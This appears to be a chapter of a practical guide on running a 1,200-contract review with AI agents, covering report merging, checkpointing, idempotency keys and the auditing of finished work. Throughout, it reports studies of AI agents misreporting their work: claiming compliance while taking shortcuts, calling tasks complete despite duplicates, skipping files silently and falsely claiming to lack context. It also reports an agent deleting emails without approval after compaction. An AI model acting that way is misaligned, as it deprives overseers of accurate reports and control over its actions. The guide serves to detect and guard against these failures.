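The 97% is only an illustration, and it is unlikely to stay constant because some findings are probably easier to lose than others. Suppose that 90% of findings always survive, while the other 10%, the unusual ones, have a 70% chance of surviving each level. The first level still keeps 97% of all findings. After four levels, 92.4% survive, which is more than if every level kept 97%, but only 24% of the unusual ones do. A company looking for unusual, ruinous clauses would therefore lose most of them.

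A fixed length limit causes many more findings to be lost at the upper levels of merging than at the lower ones. If each finding takes 30 tokens and no merged report may exceed 3,000, a report can hold 100 findings. The first two levels lose nothing. At the third, the model has to merge 1,000 findings into one report and 200 into another, and it can keep only 100 in each. The final report also has room for only 100, or about 8% of the original 1,200.

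One failed merge can also lose many findings at once. A failure at the first level affects ten reports, but one at the third level can affect 1,000. The harness should save the output of every level so that it can redo a failed merge without repeating the review.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) measured fact recall, the share of expected facts that a summary contained. Summaries made by tree merging scored 41.5% on legal cases and 32.7% on books, compared with 37.3% and 25.8% for summaries written in one pass. Tree merging retained more, but both methods left out most of the expected facts. Some omission is unavoidable in a summary, and newer models may do better.

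Giving the model relevant source passages alongside the intermediate summaries raised recall on the legal cases to 44.1%. Replacing the summaries with such passages lowered recall to 35.6%.

### Accounting for every finding

The company can keep the full table beside the memo and have each statement in the memo cite the rows behind it, so that any finding the memo leaves out is still in the table. Code should also supply everything that doesn't require judgement, such as how many contracts make the buyer pay, the amounts and the exact quotations. The model can refer to a quotation by its identifier and let the code insert the text, so the model can't round a number or drop an exception.

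The model's remaining job is to group the findings, decide which ones matter most and explain why. Suppose the subagents' notes describe 300 unusual clauses, each with an identifier such as 0388-2. The model has to record a decision for every one:

| Finding | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0388-2 | Keep as point 4 of the memo | The supplier pays only if the carrier is insured |
| 0389-1 | Merge into 0388-2 | Same condition, same supplier |
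| 0518-1 | Leave in the table only | Liability can't exceed €500 |

If the model keeps 40 findings, merges 222 and leaves 21 in the table only, it has decided on 283. Code compares the identifiers, finds the 17 without a decision and sends them back to the model. The table of decisions also logs merged duplicates, so anyone who doubts a merge can read the original findings and undo it.

*Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) includes a similar prompt. A model combines proposed issues into a list of 3 to 15 and must account for every one. For each final issue, it lists the identifiers of the issues it merged and gives a reason for the merge. The prompt tells the model not to combine issues just because they concern the same product, and the result is a proposal for review. The cap of 15 is less risky here than in an ordinary summary, because reviewers can use the identifiers to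 find the originals.

A model could pass this check even if it put 150 findings in a group called "other issues", since every identifier would have a place. It could also pass if it cited 0388-2 beside a sentence that gets the condition wrong. A person should therefore read the largest groups, a random sample of the merged and omitted findings, and the findings behind each main point in the memo.

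### When a synthesis is worth its losses

The condition in contract 0388 and the missing requirement in 0871 together leave the company without cover, but a table can't show that. *ToM* (2025) calls the loss of such connections the major challenge for map-reduce, because each worker handles its part independently. A synthesis can restore these connections only if it receives the right information.

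*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested what that information has to be. One agent had a customer's order, including the type of connector, and another had the product's specifications. When each agent reported only its estimate of the probability of a match, combining the estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents passed their facts to a final model instead, it got all 60 right. The estimates were exact for two of the three models tested, so reporting only a probability had left out necessary information. Two contract reports that each conclude "low risk" have the same problem if they leave out the clauses the model needs to combine them.

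It can be hard to know in advance which facts will matter. In another test, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another knew which entry was relevant. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the first agent sent as many entries as would fit, 74 of 100 answers were correct, compared with all 100 when the second agent first asked for the entry it needed. In a smaller test of 50 cases, a more compact format fitted the whole table into the message, and every answer was correct.

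Sending the final model everything isn't always enough either. Given a complete table of 1,024 entries, it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as many tokens for reasoning. These were artificial tasks with fairly small models, but they support giving the model that writes the memo a compact table of all the records and a tool for looking up the full clause behind any row.

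The company can then have the model search for connections as a separate task. Code groups related records, as it did when forming the batches, but it can now also use details the subagents recorded, such as the carrier. The model records any connection as a new finding that cites both contracts. The code adds that finding to the table and leaves the original rows unchanged, so if the model overlooks a connection, the company still has the original table.

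## Saving progress and resuming an interrupted job

With one worker, the 120 batches take about 12 hours, and in that time a computer may restart or the account may reach its usage limit. A checkpoint is a saved record of progress that lets an interrupted job resume. Without one, the company would have to start again at the first contract or guess where the agents stopped.

### What a checkpoint has to hold

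| Part | Why the resumed job needs it |
|---|---|
| The work list with every status | It shows which contracts are still open |
| The finished records, with their quotations | The final table needs the answers as well as the ticks |
| The contracts in progress, with agent and start time | An agent may have read them only in part |
| Failed attempts and their reasons | Otherwise the harness may retry a hopeless contract forever |
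| The brief, the schema and the script | Later answers have to follow the same rules as earlier ones |
| The model version | The pilot tested only one model |
| A fingerprint of each contract file | It shows whether the text has changed since an agent read it |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, so any edit to the file changes the code. For 1,200 contracts, the checkpoint takes up roughly a megabyte, so there is little reason to leave anything out.

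### Why compaction can't replace a checkpoint

Compaction also carries work forward, but anything its summary leaves out does not reach the model in later steps, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, even though the prompt explicitly asked the model to keep such constraints. Because each summary built on the one before, about two rules were missing by the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex about 2.7.

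The researchers also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the contract review, a summary would therefore probably keep the question of who pays for damage, but it would be more likely to drop a rule such as "Never infer an answer from another contract". Without that rule, an agent might fill in rows for contracts it never opened.

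In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait.

In tests by Salle and colleagues, compaction did little harm to the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows. The researchers attribute this to the files on disk, which an agent can reread. By contrast, they cite an earlier experiment in which an agent that relied on compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input. Reviewing contracts would resemble the second task if the agent kept its answers only in the conversation.

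Besides rereading the work list, the harness should therefore insert the brief word for word after every compaction. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they extracted the user's constraints separately and appended them to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction.

### Saving the result before the status

Suppose a subagent reports that the buyer pays under contract 0731. The harness must then save the record with the answer and mark the contract "done" on the work list, but it may crash between the two writes.

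If the harness writes the status first, the work list shows 0731 as done although no record exists, so the resumed job skips the contract. If the harness saves the record first, 0731 is still marked in progress, and the resumed job gives it to a second subagent. The company pays for about 10,000 extra input tokens, but the contract isn't skipped. Saving the record first is safer whenever repeating the work does no harm.

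A database can close this gap by writing the record and the tick in a single transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. Another solution is to drop the tick and count a contract as done only if it has a valid record.

Neither solution helps if the crash comes after the subagent finishes but before the harness has saved anything. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes this case for its durable execution software, which records a program's steps so that the program can continue after a crash. If a worker finishes a task but crashes just before reporting it, the recorded history doesn't show the task as complete, and Temporal runs it again.

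AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets developers choose what happens to an interrupted step. By default, its software runs the step again, which engineers call at-least-once execution. In at-most-once mode, the software confirms that it has recorded the start of the step before running it, so after a crash the record shows that the step may already have run.

### Jobs where repeating does harm

An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. Writing an answer into the row for contract 0731 is idempotent because a second write replaces the first, but adding a new row to the table isn't, because doing it twice creates a duplicate.

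Sending an email isn't idempotent either. If the company has agents email every supplier whose contract lacks a liability clause, repeating a step sends a second email. The usual protection is to send an identifier, called an idempotency key, with the request. The service then ignores any repeat request with the same key.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for email, billing and similar tasks. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked before retrying and repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of cases. Offering a key for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across four models. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed,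 so its report does not help to find duplicates.

Almost all the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. In two cases, the agent had made up a new key for the retry. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found the same habit in a small pilot with one weaker model. In that pilot, keys chosen by the model didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same action a new key each time it rewrote its code. The harness should create the key instead. The work list already gives each letter an identifier, so the key could be the job's name followed by that identifier, such as "0731".

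Keys don't prevent every kind of damage. Trofimov and Novikov also studied 143 cases in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes, and estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries left damage behind. Two-thirds of these harmful recoveries duplicated something, but the others deleted data or made a new, incorrect change, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the models in the sample are old, so current ones may do better.

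If a service doesn't accept keys, the harness can instead record "sending" before the letter goes out and, after a crash, ask a person to check any contract with that status. A missing letter is usually easier to fix than a double payment, but the harness must never count "sending" as done.

### How often to save

If the harness saves only at the end of each batch of 50 contracts, a crash loses about 25 contracts of work on average. With batches of ten, it loses about five. These figures are per worker, so if a computer with 16 workers crashes, the company loses about 80 contracts of work even with batches of ten. Saving after every contract reduces the loss to the 16 contracts that the workers are reading at that moment.

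For this, the subagents need a tool that saves one record at a time. If they return all ten records in their final message, as in the earlier brief, the harness has nothing to save until the batch ends.

### How three products resume work

Claude Code can relaunch a dynamic workflow that someone has stopped. It goes through the subagents in the order they started and reuses the saved results of those that finished. But according to Anthropic, if a subagent failed, Claude Code reruns it and every subagent that started after it, including those that had finished. If batch 5 of the 120 fails and all the others succeed, a relaunch reuses four results and repeats 116 batches. It would be much cheaper to keep the records outside the workflow and start a new run with only the ten missing contracts.

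The saved results also belong to a session. A user who exits Claude Code can reopen the same session and ask for a relaunch, but a new session starts the workflow from the beginning. When an interactive run reaches a subscriber's usage limit, it can wait for the limit to reset, at most twice. In a non-interactive run, the affected subagents fail. A job started in the evening could therefore have dozens of failed batches by morning.

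Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps the record of a session separate from the harness, the program that writes it. In the first version, everything ran in one container, an isolated environment on a server, and if the container failed, the session was lost. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic moved the session into a log outside the harness. The harness can add entries to this log but can't change existing ones. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. The log also keeps the messages that compaction removes from the context, so the harness can retrieve them.

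Anthropic gives no figures for how reliably sessions recover. The log is also inconvenient for a long list, because it records what happened but doesn't directly list which contracts are still open. Code has to derive that from the log or keep a separate work list.

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents a job as a graph of steps, some of which can run in parallel. It saves a full checkpoint after each round of steps. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, it also saves each parallel branch's output as soon as that branch finishes. If batch 5 of 120 parallel batches fails and the rest finish, a resumed run should repeat only batch 5. Developers can choose when LangGraph saves. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run ends, so a crash loses everything from that run. In "sync" mode, it finishes saving before the next step starts.

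According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed run starts at the beginning of the interrupted step. If one step reads ten contracts and crashes on the tenth, it reads all ten again unless the developer has made each contract a separate task.

A framework's behaviour can differ from its documentation. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks in July 2026. When one branch raised an ordinary error, LangGraph 1.2.9 kept the finished work of the other branches, as documented. When Khan killed the whole process and resumed in a new one, LangGraph repeated finished work even though it had saved the result. CrewAI also repeated finished work, and its saved state showed no sign of the duplicate. Repeating work in the contract review would only waste money, but in a job that sends letters, suppliers would receive the same letter twice.

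### Stopping early near the context limit

Sometimes an agent ends a job early without crashing, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did near its context limit. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Anthropic's earlier harness therefore relied on context resets, with a written handover to a fresh agent. According to Anthropic, resets make the harness more complicated, use more tokens and lengthen waits. The handover also has to contain everything the next agent needs.

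The previous model had needed the resets, but Anthropic called them "dead weight" with Claude Opus 4.5.

The problem may not be gone for good. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for compacting their own context and a warning when space was running out. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave its answer when warned, while the other three mostly compacted and continued. The researchers had limited the context to 64,000 tokens for this test, and an early answer isn't necessarily incomplete. Still, Opus 5.5, a newer model in a different harness, behaved much like Sonnet 4.5.

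Whether a model gives up early also depends on the type of task. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a puzzle that took up to 4,095 moves, and counted how often they gave up claiming they lacked room, although the puzzles fitted within their limits. Such claims accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet 4.5 had caused Anthropic much trouble on long coding jobs, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Training on examples without such claims cut the behaviour by more than half, so developers can reduce it in the model itself.

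A company that uses resets only to keep the model from stopping early should test whether each new model still needs them. The contract review has other reasons to start each batch in a fresh session, including the lower cost and the faster progress that Lyu and colleagues saw after a restart. Each new session uses the work list to pick up where the last one ended. With about 60,000 tokens of contracts per batch, the sessions stay far below the limit of a model with a one-million-token window.

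### How a resumed job loses items

A status can be out of date. If the computer crashes while 16 workers each have ten contracts, the work list will still show 160 contracts as in progress, and a program that looks only for pending contracts will never pick them up. Before continuing, the program should make sure that the old workers have stopped and then return their unfinished contracts to pending. If an old worker is still running, the same contract can be processed twice. When Khan had 16 processes resume the same paused LangGraph job at once, the approved action ran 16 times.

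The contracts or the instructions may have changed since the first run. If the legal department adds an amendment to contract 0388 overnight, the saved answer may be wrong. Claude Code's workflows wouldn't detect this, because they compare the subagents' prompts, and the prompt still contains the same identifier. Comparing the file's fingerprint with the saved one reveals the change. Each record should also include the version of the brief, so that if the definition of "damage" is corrected, answers based on the old one can be found and reviewed. The new answer should replace the old one in the table. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents that kept outdated facts in memory did worse than agents with no memory.

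When the job resumes, the program should skip only contracts with a valid answer or an approved exclusion. If it skips every contract that has a record, it will also skip those recorded as "failed: timed out" and treat them as finished.

Code can guard against all three problems by working out the statuses afresh:

```
stop_old_workers()

for item in work_list:
    record = records.get(item.id)
    if item.status == "excluded":
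        continue
    if (valid_answer(record)
            and record.file_hash == hash(item.file)
            and record.brief == current_brief):
        item.status = "done"
    elif item.failures < 3:
        item.status = "pending"
    else:
        item.status = "failed"
```

An optimistic progress note is harder to guard against, because the next agent reads it as plain text. If the last agent wrote "contracts up to 0800 reviewed, only a few left", the next one may start at 0801 and never review the 30 that were skipped. Agents in new sessions misjudged Anthropic's half-built website in a similar way. Code should therefore write the progress part of the note, including the number of unreviewed contracts and their identifiers. The agent can add what it learned, for example that scanned contracts need text recognition.

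The company can test all of this during the pilot by killing the job on purpose. Khan did so after every save, but a simpler test is to stop the process at ten random moments during the run on the lawyer's 100 contracts. One of the stops should fall between saving a record and updating its status, which a developer can arrange by adding a pause to the code. After each restart, the program should list as open exactly those contracts that lack a valid answer. If it leaves any out, the resumed job will skip them.

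## Checking the finished work against the list

Someone at the company now has to decide whether to accept the review, using the table of answers, the memo and a closing message in which the orchestrator reports success. The message is the weakest evidence of the three, so it makes sense to start with the table.

### Reconciling the identifiers

Reconciliation compares the results with the frozen work list, identifier by identifier. A short program can do it:

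```
missing    = identifiers on the list but not in the results
invented   = identifiers in the results but not on the list
duplicated = identifiers that occur more than once in the results
```

All three must be empty, and every contract must be done, failed or excluded. A row count can't replace this check, because duplicated or invented rows can offset missing ones.

In the contract review, 1,190 contracts had accepted records and ten didn't. After the last retries, the company has an explanation for each of the ten:

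| Status | Contracts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 1,190 | The saved answer passed the evidence check |
| Failed | 7 | Four need a password, two depend on an agreement nobody has found, and one is an unreadable scan |
| Excluded | 3 | Expired, with the legal department's approval |
| Pending or in progress | 0 | |
| Total | 1,200 | |

Coverage is 1,190 of the 1,197 contracts that needed review, or 99.4%.

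This result is only as reliable as the statuses. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) points out that if the agent writes the field being checked, the check shows only that the agent is consistent with its own records.

### Checking what the agents read

An agent can fill in a row without reading the contract, and a reader of the finished text will rarely notice. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open files one at a time. With the default wording, none of six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it all ten times and took a shortcut each time. Nine people who saw only the agents' text identified none of the 15 sessions in which an agent had complied, although the log of tool calls showed which ones they were.

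The experiment is a good reason to check the log before reading any agent's account of its work, even though these models are old and a shortcut doesn't prove that a file went unread.

A contract counts as read only if its text appears in a tool result. Comparing that text with the file shows how much of the contract reached the model. OverclaimBench requires only a single distinctive line to appear, which is too lenient a test for accepting a contract review.

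Suppose the company's code compares every line of each contract with the text in the subagents' tool results. It finds that the subagents received 1,171 of the 1,190 finished contracts in full, 14 in part and five not at all. All five have the answer "no such clause", so the earlier check had no quotation to look up. The 19 contracts go back to pending. After a second attempt, the subagents have read 1,186 contracts in full and only the delivery and liability sections of the other four, which are very long.

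The code should use the full log. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested whether a condensed log is enough to find rule violations by agents that operate a computer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model scored 0.896 with the full log and 0.743 to 0.770 with condensed logs. Most of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which the condensed logs left out.

Who writes the log also matters. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes a separate log that the harness can't alter, and compares it in both directions with the harness's own record to find missing or invented entries in that record.

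Other audit tools start from the agent's claims. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents one for Codex sessions. Code first turns the transcript into an ordered list of records, one for each message, tool call or result. A model then groups the records and links them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can start at a sentence in the final report and follow the links back to the file or command output behind it.

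In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run. Links showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much of the function's behaviour had been tested. In the contract review, the same method could link a point in the memo to the clause it rests on.

The records come from code, but the links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the result as an aid to auditing and keep the original records visible. They give no figures for how many false claims the tool catches. The tool doesn't count unread files, so it can't replace the comparison with the work list.

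*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that works from a list of requirements. It checks the log to see whether the agent used the required tools and sources, followed the steps in the right order, and reported values that match the tool outputs. For each requirement, it gives a verdict and a receipt, which is the evidence for that verdict.

None of these checks shows that a model understood what it read. For that, the company needs some contracts with answers it can trust.

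### Rereading a random sample

A lawyer can reread a random sample of the finished contracts. Code should draw the sample after the agents have stopped, and the lawyer should answer each question before seeing the agents' answer.

If a share *p* of the answers is wrong, the chance that 60 random contracts contain no wrong answer is:

(1 − p)^60

At *p* = 4.9%, this chance is about 5%. So if the lawyer finds no fault in 60 contracts, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 4.9%. That still allows up to about 58 wrong answers among the 1,190. To lower the limit to 1%, the lawyer would have to check about 300 contracts and find no fault. If the lawyer finds one fault among the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

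A sample is also a poor way to find a few disastrous errors. If the agents made such errors in five contracts, the chance that the sample of 60 includes any of those five is only about 23%.

Sampling works better on a small group that is likely to contain errors. Suppose 158 of the answers are "no such clause". If the lawyer rereads 60 of these and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that at most six of the 158 are wrong. The limit is this low because the lawyer has read more than a third of the group.

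The calculation assumes that the lawyer notices every fault. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) deals with inspectors who miss some. If the lawyer catches only 80% of the faults, the 4.9% limit rises to about 6.1%.

### Planting contracts with known answers

The company can also mix in invented contracts whose answers it already knows. If it plants 20 and the agents skip 10% of all contracts at random, the chance that they read all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The company therefore has about an 88% chance of detecting the skipping. If the agents skip only 2%, that chance falls to about 33%.

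The planted contracts should be in different batches. If the agents skip 12 of 120 batches and all 20 planted contracts are in two batches, the test catches the problem only about 19% of the time.

The answers should be easy to find, so that a miss probably means no agent read the contract. If 20 contracts were as hard as the defects in OverclaimBench, an agent that read everything would still miss three or four. Smyth and colleagues tested each defect beforehand by confirming that a model reported it when shown only the relevant files, and stopped reporting it once they removed it. The company can test its planted contracts the same way.

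The agents' list then has 1,220 entries. A separate list, which the agents can't see, identifies the 20 that the code must remove before reconciliation.

Bryson (2026), in *The Fourth Rule of The Foundry*, tested an agent that he relied on to explain unfamiliar code. Its reports were tidy and confident, but he had noticed things missing when he reviewed his agents' work. He built a practice project of 191 files, planted 48 facts and some decoys in it, and ran the agent three times. The agent missed 13 facts (27%) in each of the first two runs and found all 48 in the third. It invented nothing, but it never mentioned the files it hadn't opened.

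The third run showed that the agent could find everything, so Bryson concluded that it had been skimming. He gave each file to a separate reader that could only read, and split files of more than about 1,000 lines into overlapping sections. The main agent now checks the readers' results against its list of files, sends another reader for each gap, and lists any unread files at the end of its report.

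The new version found all 48 facts in all three runs. If it still failed two times out of three, as the old one had, it would have only about a 4% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so it has very probably improved. But three runs on one project can't show that it never skips a file. The cost per run rose from about $0.47 to $2.31. Using the cheapest model for everything cost less, but one of those runs lost its entire report.

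### Comparing two separate passes

Planted contracts show whether agents skip items, but not how many real findings they have missed. If the company wants to find every clause that makes the buyer pay without limit, it can estimate how many there are by running two separate passes.

The first pass finds 80 such clauses and the second finds 70, with 56 in common. The first pass therefore found 56 of the second pass's 70 clauses, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the clauses too, its 80 findings imply a total of 100:

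total ≈ (80 × 70) ÷ 56 = 100

Together the passes found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different clauses, which leaves about six that both missed. Biologists have long used this method to estimate animal populations. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived more exact formulas, which give about seven missed clauses here with a standard deviation of 3.6. The simple formula is misleading when both passes find exactly the same clauses, because it then implies that none are missing.

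The method assumes that every clause is equally easy to find and that the passes are independent. Two passes by the same model usually violate both assumptions. Suppose there are really 150 clauses, and 50 of them use wording the model never detects. Both passes miss those 50, and the counts are still 80, 70 and 56. The formula again gives a total of 100, although 56 clauses are missing instead of six. False alarms can make the estimate too high, so a person should confirm the findings first.

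The bug-finding benchmark *PROBE* shows how large the error can be. On average, one run of GPT-5.6 Luna reported 2,636 different bugs, and a second run repeated about 57% of them. From those figures, the two-pass formula would estimate a total of about 4,600. But five runs together reported 5,689 different bugs, and ten reported 7,472. Some of the extra reports were false alarms, which accumulate with every run, but the formula still clearly underestimated how many bugs the model would report.

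Using a different model for the second pass should help, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. In *PROBE*, other models found only 5% of the real bugs that nine Luna runs had all missed, compared with the 12–17% expected if their misses were unrelated. The company should therefore treat the estimate of six missing clauses as a minimum.

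### A second agent as checker

A second agent can check far more contracts than a lawyer can, but it can easily repeat the first agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues say the main difficulty is that checkers share the worker's information. They cite a test in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

Claude Code has a built-in checker of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user sets a condition with the command `/goal`, and after each turn a small, fast model, rather than the model that did the work, judges whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, Claude starts another turn. But FlowMCP's *Harness and `/goal`* warns that the checker reads only the conversation and can't open a file. If the condition is "all contracts reviewed" and the agent writes that it has reviewed them all, the checker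 has little other evidence to use.

A better condition would be that the reconciliation program has just run and reported no open or missing contracts. The program's output is then in the conversation. Having a Stop hook run the program is safer still, because no model has to judge the result.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody has told them to look for it and what kind to expect. Runs in which the agent cheated and overstated its work also tended to look better to reviewers while accomplishing less.

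Switching a checker to a stronger model fixes only some of its errors. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaced GPT-5.6-luna with GPT-5.6-terra in a checking system and found that the stronger model located evidence better. But both models approved a faulty database repair because they compared it with the agent's own repaired database. Both also rejected a correct program because it used a module that the task hadn't named.

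For the contracts, the checker should therefore start with an empty context and receive the original contract and the question, without the first agent's answer. Ideally, it should be a model from another developer. Code compares the two answers, and a lawyer reads the contracts where they differ. If checking everything costs too much, the company can start with the 158 "no such clause" answers.

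### When to run another round

If reconciliation or the transcript check finds a gap, the missing contracts need another attempt. Deciding whether to repeat a search for findings is harder, because no list shows when the search is complete.

Repeated runs on difficult code keep producing new findings for a while. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of one program each reported 125 to 147 suspicious places. Together they reported 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans. Three scans found 75.8% of the 243 on average, and five found 85.7%.

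Repeating a run gains less on easier material. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security vendor's study of small test programs, reports that 85% of the known flaws that models found at least once turned up in all five identical runs. About half of the reports that didn't match a known flaw appeared in only one run.

Running several models can be a better use of money than rerunning one. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 known security flaws. Four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, and one pass by each of the four leading models found only slightly more, 68 on average. But twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 and cost $66, while the best model's four passes cost $128. All forty runs with the same setup together found 84. The researchers work for the company whose system originally discovered the flaws.

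Adding more models also has limits. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), the three leading agents together found about nine in ten of the target flaws. All eight agents together found only one more flaw than the top four.

Agents can't find something they never receive, however many rounds they run. The program in *The History Is the Detector* contained 21 known vulnerabilities, but only five got past the earlier filtering steps to the agent. If a search keeps returning the same findings, it may be more useful to check the filter than to repeat the search.

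A third pass that caught three-quarters of the estimated seven missing buyer-pays clauses would find about five. It would probably find fewer with the same model, since the remaining clauses are likely to be the hard ones. The company can weigh the price of a pass against the number of clauses it would probably find and the damage one could do. If a single clause could cost millions, another pass by a different model costs little by comparison.

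### What the final report should contain

The person who accepts the finished work needs a report that separates what the agents read, what they answered and what someone checked. "Reviewed" can mean any of these, so the report should avoid the word. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend stating what was checked and where, separately from how confident the checker is.

A truthful report on the contracts might read:

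> The frozen work list contains 1,200 contracts. Of these, 1,190 are done, 7 failed and 3 are excluded. The attached list gives the identifiers of the last ten and the reasons. Subagents did all the reading. They read 1,186 of the finished contracts in full, but only the sections on delivery and liability in 0214, 0655, 0903 and 1102. Code found the quoted wording in the original contract for 1,032 answers. The other 158 answers are "no such clause" and have no quotation to check. A lawyer reread 60 randomly chosen contracts and found no errors in the answers. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 4.9% of the answers are wrong. The agents also answered all 20 planted contracts correctly. Nobody compared the work list with the purchasing department's register, so contracts that appear only in the register are not covered.

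As with the memo, code should fill in the numbers and identifiers, here from the work list, the log and the saved checks. Asking the agent to describe its own scope isn't enough. The OverclaimBench prompts included that request, and most of the incomplete runs were still misleading.

The list of gaps should name each contract, just as Bryson's agent now names each unread file. The company can then accept the 1,190 answers and assign each of the seven failed contracts to a person with a deadline.
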